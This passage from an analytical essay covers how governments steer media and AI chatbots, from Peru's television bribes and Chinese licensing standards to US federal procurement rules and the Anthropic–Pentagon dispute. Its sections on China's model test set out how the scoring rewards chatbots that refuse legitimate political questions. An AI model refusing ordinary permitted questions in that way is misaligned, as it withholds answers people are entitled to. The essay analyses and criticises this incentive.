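Montesinos paid the television channels a total of more than $3 million a month. He paid less than $300,000 a month to the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress and perhaps $250,000 to judges, although the figure for judges is partly guesswork because the records are incomplete. The most popular channel alone received $1.5 million a month. Another signed a $500,000-a-month contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and barred any mention of candidates for president or Congress without his written approval.

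Montesinos may have paid television owners more than judges partly because the owners were richer, and a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them. But the channels were also heavily in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe. McMillan and Zoido give more weight to bargaining power. Fujimori's party was ten seats short of a majority in 2000, and Montesinos could look for those ten among 69 opposition members. He bribed 17, so no single member could hold out for more. With television, as in Besley and Prat's model, he had to buy every widely watched channel, which let each owner demand a higher price.

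Their other explanation concerns what viewers learn about each other. Someone who hears privately that the government is corrupt may stay at home, unsure whether anyone else knows or would join a protest. When the evening news reports it, viewers know that millions of others have seen it too. Economists call this common knowledge, and it helps people act together.

The government could also use force against media owners, but this provoked opposition. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down an offer of $19 million to give the government a veto over his news programmes. After the channel investigated Montesinos, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, and therefore of his right to own a television channel. Demonstrations followed in Lima, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru.

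Montesinos did not try to control every news outlet. On one tape he dismisses the respected newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies. The newspaper's owners also had a small cable channel, Channel N, with an audience in the tens of thousands. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos bribing another member of Congress, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, despite his threats, and the government collapsed. A government that pressures only the largest suppliers may therefore have misjudged the danger from small ones, so the fact that it ignores them does not show that they are harmless to it.

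The bribes show how much Montesinos believed television was worth. He followed the coverage closely and had his staff measure how many minutes each bulletin gave to the government, but he could have been wrong about television's effect on voters.

### Television signals and votes

The best-known evidence for that effect comes from Russia. In the 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared election results in areas with and without the signal. Where NTV was available, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower and the combined vote of the main opposition parties was 6.3 points higher. Turnout was 3.8 points lower, so the channel seems to have led some people not to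 vote as well as changing how others voted.

These are very large effects for a party, Unity, that won about 23% of the national vote. They depend on the signal's reach being unrelated to local politics once differences such as town size are taken into account. NTV supported the government's opponents, so the study measures the effect of an opposition channel, and an impartial one might have moved fewer voters. Unity was also only a few months old, so few voters can have had a settled opinion of it.

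In 2007, President Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela closed RCTV, a popular opposition television channel, and replaced it with a pro-government one. Some parts of the country could still receive a second opposition channel, Globovisión, while others lost opposition television altogether. Knight and Tribin (2022) compared these areas in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*. Ratings for the replacement channel fell, and more people watched Globovisión where they could receive it. Electoral support for Chávez then fell in places with Globovisión relative to places without it.

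Closing one opposition channel thus seems to have backfired where another remained. But this comparison between places cannot by itself show whether Chávez lost support nationally. He may have lost support where Globovisión was available and gained it where no opposition channel was left. Globovisión also broadcast mainly to large cities, where opinion could have been turning against him for other reasons.

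### Who wants uncensored news?

RCTV's viewers looked for a substitute because they had lost a channel they liked, but people who have grown up with censorship may not miss uncensored media. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by following about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave a randomly chosen group free access to a tool to bypass China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those students never used it, and the others spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

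Some students also received temporary encouragement, including prize quizzes whose answers were on those sites. They began to read foreign news and kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned about events that the government censors and became more sceptical of the government and less optimistic about the Chinese economy. They passed on a little of what they learned to other students, but too little for it to spread widely.

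Because participants were assigned at random, this is the most secure of the causal findings on media, at least for the people it covers. However, students at leading Beijing universities are unusual, and the study recorded their attitudes and intentions in a country where they could not vote the government out. Free access alone had surprisingly little effect. Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens were able to avoid it, since most of them would not try.

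### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments also buy AI for surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied purchases of facial-recognition systems by local governments in China. They combined government procurement contracts with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, taken from a database of news reports, to find out whether unrest leads to purchases, whether purchases reduce later unrest, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them.

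Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. It is harder to establish whether this reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most are those that expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied how unrest varied with the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days and police cannot control the weather. Good protest weather produced less additional unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI than it did elsewhere.

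The weather is effectively random, but cities choose how much surveillance to buy, and a city that invests heavily in cameras may also hire more police or pay off more complainants. Either could keep people from protesting. The unrest data are also imperfect because they depend on news reports, and a local government that gets better at controlling protests may also get better at keeping them out of the news.

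Farrell and colleagues argued that AI would leave autocrats worse informed. The Chinese evidence suggests that a regime can suppress protest without understanding it, at least for a time. This evidence does not directly contradict their argument, since cameras can identify people at a demonstration but not their reasons for coming. The data end before November 2022, when protests against COVID restrictions spread through several heavily monitored cities.

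Companies that won government contracts also benefited. They later developed more software for both the state and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Companies without contracts had no detectable losses. Beraja and colleagues see a loop in which the regime pays for innovation by buying tools of control, and the innovation helps it stay in power. Something similar could happen with language models. A ministry that buys an assistant from a compliant company would help pay for the product the company sells to the public, much as Hungarian state advertising made friendly newspapers more profitable.

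### From broadcasting to chatbots

The results on licences and money should apply best to AI, because the behaviour of officials and companies does not depend much on the medium. An AI company can lose a contract as easily as a newspaper can lose the lottery's advertising, and the effect depends on how badly it needs the money. State-owned firms accounted for about a quarter of the print advertising that Szeidl and Szucs studied, which is a lot for an editor to give up. A company that sells its chatbot worldwide and earns very little in a small country has no such reason to oblige that country's government, but a local start-up that depends on ministry contracts does. The lower sensitivity of Argentina's larger newspapers is consistent with this.

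The effects on votes are a much less reliable guide. Television news shows a scandal to people who tuned in for the football results, but a chatbot mostly answers the questions its users ask. If most people are like the Beijing students before anyone encouraged them, few will ask about what the government wants to hide. An honest chatbot would then do less damage to a bad government than NTV did, and a slanted one would do less to protect it. Either would mainly affect people who do ask, such as undecided voters checking a minister's claim the week before an election. There may be few of them, but they are probably easier to persuade than the average viewer.

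The influence of controlled media also depends on the type of election. Brazilian council races have a median of 45 candidates, many of whom change parties between elections, so voters know little about them and a radio station that favors a candidate can sway votes. A slanted chatbot would probably have the most influence in similar conditions, such as a local election or a referendum on an unfamiliar subject. It would probably have less in a presidential race between two famous politicians, because voters have already heard most of the arguments.

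Because chatbot conversations are private, they create little common knowledge, so a government that fears mass protest has less reason to pay to silence a chatbot than Montesinos had to pay to silence television. Privacy also helps the government tailor its message. A broadcaster has to choose one message for the whole audience, while a chatbot can give a farmer and a student different reasons to support the same party without either seeing what the other was told. Studies of radio and television cannot estimate the effect of this tailoring, so experiments with chatbots are needed.

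RCTV's closure was obvious to Venezuelans because another channel was broadcasting in its place. If a government bans a popular chatbot, its users may react as Venezuelans did and move to whatever independent service remains. A chatbot that stays available but leaves things out without saying so gives them no such prompt to switch. It is more like Origo after its change of owner, but anyone could compare Origo with its rival by counting the corruption stories on each, as Szeidl and Szucs did, while a researcher comparing chatbots first has to think of the right questions to ask them.

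Unless the government blocks rival chatbots, switching is much easier than it was in Venezuela, where viewers outside Globovisión's range could not receive the channel. This probably makes slant harder to sustain among users who already distrust the government. But the students in Beijing had free access to uncensored news and mostly ignored it, so the effort of switching cannot have been the only obstacle. They changed their habits when somebody gave them a reason to look. Well-publicised comparisons of models' answers might therefore do more good than adding another independent model to the market.

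Measuring how chatbots affect real votes will be difficult because a company that changes its chatbot usually changes it for the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Enikolopov and colleagues could compare areas with and without NTV, and Knight and Tribin could do the same for Globovisión. To make a similar comparison, researchers would need a government to introduce a state-run assistant in some regions a year or two before the others, preferably for reasons unrelated to politics, with an election in between.

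## Licensing rules that decide which models may be offered

China has the most complete system for deciding which AI models companies may offer to the public. An elected government could copy most of its rules on what an AI company must do before it starts operating. But China's experience can't be used to judge whether licensing wins votes, because its ruling party faces no competitive elections.

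### What the Interim Measures require

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and which are translated in AGORA (2023), an online collection of AI laws. Article 1 gives the official reasons for them: the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Much of the text would look ordinary in a democracy. It forbids discrimination, protects personal information and requires companies to make their services more accurate.

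The political requirements are in a single clause of Article 4, which says that anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The clause also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Some of these terms have no clear limit. For example, an accurate account of a bank collapse or a failed flood defence could harm the nation's image, and the clause has no exception for true statements.

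Article 17 of the Measures requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The Measures do not define either phrase. A draft from April 2023 would have required an assessment of every provider that served the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version is narrower, and it also exempts companies and universities that do not offer their systems to the public. The government thus concentrated its checks on AI that could influence what people think or help them organise.

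Other articles make the clause on values enforceable:

- Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of whatever its model writes.
- Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.
- Article 19 obliges companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.
- Article 20 lets the state use "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.
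- Article 21 allows regulators to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

Article 9 is harder on an AI company than it would be on a newspaper, because an editor can read a story before printing it, but nobody at the company sees a chatbot's answer before the user does. The company can protect itself only by making the model cautious in advance.

### Filing, registration and the number of services

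A company that wants to launch a chatbot must file its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and file the generative AI service separately with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). An app that only calls a model that has already passed goes through a simpler local registration.

The law calls this procedure a filing rather than a permit, but the difference is small in practice. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes it as government approval before release. Officials can also make filing easier, as in Beijing, where they offer companies one-to-one guidance and the average filing now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

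The number of approved services has grown quickly. In early 2024 there were only 40 approved models and applications, according to Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. The later figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the latest notice from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

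| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Applied to AI, Besley and Prat's model suggests that a government would use licensing to keep the number of suppliers low. China has instead let the number quadruple in less than two years. It can do this because every supplier accepts the same conditions on entry. In the model, silence is expensive to buy because a supplier can profit from being the only honest one. That reward is close to nothing in China, where a chatbot company that broke those conditions would risk suspension before it could profit.

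China imposes its conditions on small suppliers as well as large ones. The government may fear that a single honest answer would spread, as the tape shown on Peru's small Channel N did. But a uniform rule is also easier to administer than one that requires deciding which companies matter, so the inclusion of small suppliers is weak evidence of that fear.

Foreign suppliers are not exempt. Apple has completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A foreign company that refuses the licensing terms could lose access to a large market.

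### The test a model has to pass

A national standard turns "core socialist values", a phrase too vague for engineers to work with, into numerical criteria. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the version in force since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration. The organisations that drafted it include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and many of the companies that have to meet it, among them Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

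The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under socialist core values and nine under discrimination. The rest concern commercial violations, individual rights and the reliability of specialised services such as medical advice. The assessment then draws on three banks of test questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of every risk |
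| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The standard says that a model must answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content, so on paper a model that avoids politics altogether breaks the rules. The two refusal thresholds also look symmetrical, since in samples of 300 a model may answer at most 15 questions that it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 that it should answer.

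The scoring still rewards developers for making their models refuse too much. Suppose 15% of a model's outputs on the 1,000 risk questions contain something forbidden, so it scores 85% and fails. If the developer makes it refuse half of the questions at random, the forbidden share falls to 7.5%, because an ordinary refusal contains none of the listed risks. The model then scores 92.5% and passes, although it is no better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones.

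A larger problem is that many real questions belong in neither refusal bank. "Who wrote the national anthem?" is safe, and a request for help in overthrowing the government is plainly forbidden. A question about why a province cannot pay its teachers is somewhere in between. The following example, with invented numbers, compares two settings of the same model:

| Share of questions refused | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
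|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 93% | 99% |
| Should answer | 1% | 4% |
| In neither bank | 20% | 70% |
| Result of the test | Fails | Passes |

Under the strict setting, the model refuses most of the in-between questions, which doesn't hurt the developer's test results. How much this matters depends on who writes the bank of questions the model is supposed to answer. Twenty questions about the political system could be about facts such as how many deputies sit in the legislature, or about subjects such as why the legislature abolished presidential term limits. A developer assessing its own model has a strong incentive to choose the easy kind. Regulators can set harder questions, but they probably wouldn't want models to discuss term limits.

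Random sampling adds to the pressure, because a model that wrongly answers exactly 5% of the questions it should refuse has about a 43% chance of making more than 15 such mistakes in a sample of 300. To be reasonably sure of passing, the developer has to get the rate down to about 3%. The same arithmetic applies to needless refusals, but a developer can keep those low by including easy questions in the question bank.

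Even when a model meets both thresholds, most of the questions it refuses may be legitimate. If 100 of 10,000 political questions ought to be refused under the rules, a model at the permitted error rates refuses 95 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. About five in six of its refusals are mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian described the same false-alarm problem in systems that predict dissent.

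Competition discourages evasion, since users may leave a chatbot that keeps changing the subject. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. Competitive pressure is probably weakest on political questions, because every permitted chatbot faces the same test and few people choose one for its political answers.

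### Control before training and after release

The standard also covers the text a model learns from. Developers must sample each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", they may not use any of the source, including the permitted content. After filtering, inspectors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be clean.

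Under this rule, a few sensitive investigations are enough to exclude a whole newspaper from the training data, while newspapers that publish none stay in. Excluding whole newspapers could change a model's general outlook more than excluding only the investigations would, though how strictly developers apply the rule is unclear from the standard's text.

Other provisions control models after release. Developers must maintain a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it at least once a week. They can respond to a new scandal by adding a minister's name to the list, which takes minutes, instead of waiting to retrain the model. Models that run on a phone must also have a keyword filter and receive updates to it whenever the phone connects to the internet. They need their own filter because their answers never pass through the company's servers.

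The provider also has to announce that it will suspend service to users who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. Someone who has read that notice may decide not to ask a second question about a protest, and an audit of the model's answers will not detect this self-censorship.

### The enforcement campaigns

In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* describes a first phase covering illegal applications, the labelling of AI-generated content and control of the technology at its source. By late June the regulator had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

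Much of Shanghai's crackdown on AI content would have had public support in any country. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists among the targets tools that digitally undress people and the unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, but also unregistered AI services. The city took down about 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, and the published total does not separate tools for making fake nudes from unregistered chatbots.

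The regulator's account of the campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, is more explicit about politics. Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. The security company 360 and the firm DeepInsight Technology improved their systems for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The campaign therefore covered both training data and output filters.

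A second campaign followed in 2026. The official reasons, reported in Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), were disinformation, harm to minors, the distortion of literary classics and large amounts of low-grade material that officials call "digital swill". Regulators also checked whether large models were registered and whether their safety reviews worked. By July they had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, four times as many as in the first phase a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also removed nine open-source datasets.

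Huawei responded by checking whether AI services in its app store had filed with the CAC. This extends the regulator's reach with little extra work for the state, because a developer who ignores the CAC now also loses access to Huawei's customers. China has long delegated censorship to internet platforms in a similar way.

The Measures, the standard and the campaign reports show that the government has the power to exclude a model for its political answers, that companies must prevent such answers, and that regulators act on both. They do not show how any particular model behaves, since a company may comply badly or go further than the law requires. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than foreign ones, but caution that their comparison does not prove regulation is the cause.

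### India and Turkey: controls without a filing system

Elected governments have tried parts of this approach with much less bureaucracy. On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry said such models could mislead people, and it also told platforms not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

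The advisory contained no test and no deadline for a decision. In one respect this gave officials more freedom than the Chinese standard does, since a company that passes a published test can at least point to its score. Every large language model makes some errors, so "unreliable" could have described any of them. Instead of banning a critical chatbot, a ministry with such a power can leave the application unanswered until after polling day.

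Start-ups and investors objected, and the minister replied that the requirement applied only to large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission but kept the duty to warn users that a model may be unreliable. The episode is evidence that an elected government considered a permission rule and that public criticism could reverse it within two weeks. The timing gave voters a reason to ask whether the ministry intended to favour the ruling party, but the episode is not evidence that it did.

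Turkey restricted a chatbot's answers after they had appeared online. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some of the content that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced on the social network X, after it gave answers that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The city's chief prosecutor had requested the block and opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The authorities presented the block as a way to protect public order.

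Some of Grok's answers were crude abuse, so the case is a poor example of a government suppressing criticism. The law behind it is more worrying, because it protects the head of state from insult but does not protect a challenger. A company cannot easily train a model to criticize one man harshly without ever insulting him, so its safest course is to have the model say little about him. Grok was unusually exposed because it replies to users in public on X, where a prosecutor can read the answers. An insult in a private chatbot conversation would normally reach one person, so a government that relied on courts alone would miss most of what chatbots say about it. Licensing avoids this problem because the government tests the model before anyone uses it.

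*人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that Russia's State Duma passed a bill in July 2026 to regulate AI, and that China's planning agency is speeding up work on a full AI law.

### Safety laws in American states

California, New York and Illinois also regulate the most capable models, but for a different purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, also requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

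None of these laws sets a political test. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so model output that criticizes the governor cannot qualify. Developers also don't need the state's approval before releasing a model, so officials cannot delay a release during a campaign by holding up an application.

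The laws still give officials some discretion. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and an official could look harder for violations at a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the governor. But the case would have to rest on a missing report or a broken safety commitment, and the company could use documents to dispute the claim in court. Under China's Article 4, the dispute would be about whether an answer had harmed the nation's image.

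## Government purchasing and government-run assistants

American officials cannot ban a chatbot for its political answers, but they can refuse to buy it. Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to include conditions about political content in their contracts for language models. A company can avoid these conditions by not selling to the government, whereas any company in China that wants to serve the public must follow licensing rules. The pressure to accept the American conditions therefore depends on how much the government's business is worth and what else the government can do to a company that refuses.

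### How a buyer can steer a supplier

An agency can set eligibility terms that rule out some models before anyone compares prices. After signing a contract, it can test the model with its own questions and demand corrections. It can also terminate the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model. Its harshest measure is exclusion, which bars a supplier from future work and may stop other contractors from using the supplier's products.

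Most uses of these powers are ordinary. A tax office should test whether a model gets the tax code right and drop it if it doesn't. The danger is greater when the terms concern a model's political answers and the officials who judge compliance work for a politician seeking re-election.

A government contract covers only the government's copy of a model, so it need not change the public version that voters use at home. Whether it does depends largely on how the supplier complies. Giving one customer a separate system prompt or filter costs very little, but training a separate model can be expensive. Suppose a contract brings in $25 million in profit before the cost of complying. The supplier will train a separate government model if that costs $2 million, but if it costs $30 million, the supplier will either turn down the contract or give every customer the version the government wants.

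Government contracts can also fund a company's later products, as facial-recognition contracts did in China, so a company that loses a contract may lose more than the contract's value.

### Executive Order 14319 and memorandum M-26-04

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only those language models that developers have built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

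- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

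The order justifies these principles with three examples. An image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

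Because the principles apply to how developers build a model, they could affect the version the public uses. The order reduces this effect by letting suppliers meet the neutrality principle through disclosure. A company may keep an ideological judgement in its model if it discloses that judgement, for example by showing the agency the system prompt.

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, set them out in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every agency must ask a supplier for at least the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

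If an agency wants more assurance, it can ask for much more:

- what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy;
- the system prompts, especially those that tell the model how to handle disputed questions;
- the kinds of answer that filters block;
- the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of questions on political topics;
- any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

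An independent researcher would need much the same information to find out why a model is slanted. Asking about changes made under foreign rules could reveal that a developer had adapted its model to China's licensing standard. But the disclosures go to the agency, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them, so voters would be no better able to tell whether a supplier had altered its model to please the administration.

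In his memorandum, Vought instructs agencies to treat the required disclosures as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. If an agency does so after allowing a reasonable time to fix the problem, the executive order makes the supplier pay to remove the model. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

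The rules are looser for models that agencies build themselves. Agencies must consider certain factors when deciding whether to apply the requirements, and the memorandum "expects" them to document training and testing. There is no outside buyer who could cancel a contract if an agency falls short.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so a clause it adopts can apply to suppliers across the government. GSA published a first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026 and a second on 17 June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

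The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond the executive order. Suppliers had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and a system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's own policies, though suppliers did not have to retrain their models to achieve this. If the government asked, suppliers also had to carry out, "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directives that OMB issued during the contract, so they would have been agreeing to rules not yet written.

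GSA dropped the provision on lawful purposes in June, after public comments. It issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause at once and that it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

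| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Model must be neutral and nonpartisan, with no partisan judgements built in | Neutrality requirement kept | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government tests | Its own benchmarks, which it need not disclose | Its own benchmarks | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
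| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier pays | Supplier pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The final clause is milder on ideology but gives the government more freedom to suspend a model. A supplier with a $10 million order now risks at most $2.5 million in removal costs. But an agency that wants to pressure the supplier can now suspend its model even if the model has no performance problem, and the supplier may lose income during the suspension.

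Because the executive order remains in force, GSA could remove most of the wording about the principles but not the duty behind it. Suppliers must still provide on request documents and testing methods tied to the principles, as Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

### Neutral tools or political tests?

The administration has a reasonable case. Civil servants will use these models to summarise research and draft letters, and citizens of every party pay for them. Read literally, the neutrality principle would rule out a model that flatters the president as well as one that mocks him. The order does not apply to the consumer market, and it directs OMB to avoid being too prescriptive. A government that bought slanted models without checking would be open to criticism, and developers' mistakes gave the administration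 a reason to check.

Four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected to the June draft. They argued that terms such as "historical accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological neutrality" have no definition that a developer could build to or an agency could measure against (EPIC, 2026). If officials also write the tests, they can decide which models comply, and developers may change their models to suit the politics of whichever administration is in office.

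The choice of test questions alone can decide the result. Suppose an agency rejects any model that gives slanted answers to more than 10% of its questions, and is comparing two models with opposite weaknesses:

| Share of answers that are slanted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about gender | 12% | 2% |
| Questions about taxes | 2% | 12% |
| Test with equal numbers of both | 7%, passes | 7%, passes |
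| Test with only gender questions | 12%, fails | 2%, passes |

A government could use a lopsided test to exclude model A even if every answer were marked honestly. Under the March draft, the supplier could not have shown that the test was lopsided, because the government could keep the questions secret. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. An independent body could check the questions without publishing them, but the draft did not provide for one.

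The order's wording gives some reason to expect a lopsided test. All three of its examples concern race or gender, and DEI is the only dogma it names. Its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are also subjects of academic research. A hostile official could decide that a model violated the second principle by summarising this research when asked, even if the summary satisfied the first. Vought's memorandum leaves DEI out when it restates the neutrality principle, but GSA's March draft put it back.

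The final clause left out much of this. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four groups, thought that the shorter clause left less room for political use but that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another of the groups, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

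Agencies do have the discretion that critics describe, but such discretion is common in government contracts and does not prove that they intend to abuse it. It would be evidence of abuse if an agency dropped a model for answers critical of the president but kept one that made similar errors in his favour. The public would struggle to find such a case, because agencies need not publish the suppliers' disclosures and may not publish their test results.

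### The Anthropic dispute

The government used its purchasing power much more forcefully in a dispute with Anthropic, the supplier of the model Claude. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, not political slant. The main account of the facts is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August.

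In July 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work that had fewer restrictions than the public version. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

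In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

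Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

He used two laws, so the case went to two courts. Lin struck down the designation under the first law, along with the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government imposed them.

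Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions the memorandum was meant to justify. It had claimed that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Yet it kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and was discussing using the company's newer model, Mythos. Lin also held that the department was free to choose another supplier.

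On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted the argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

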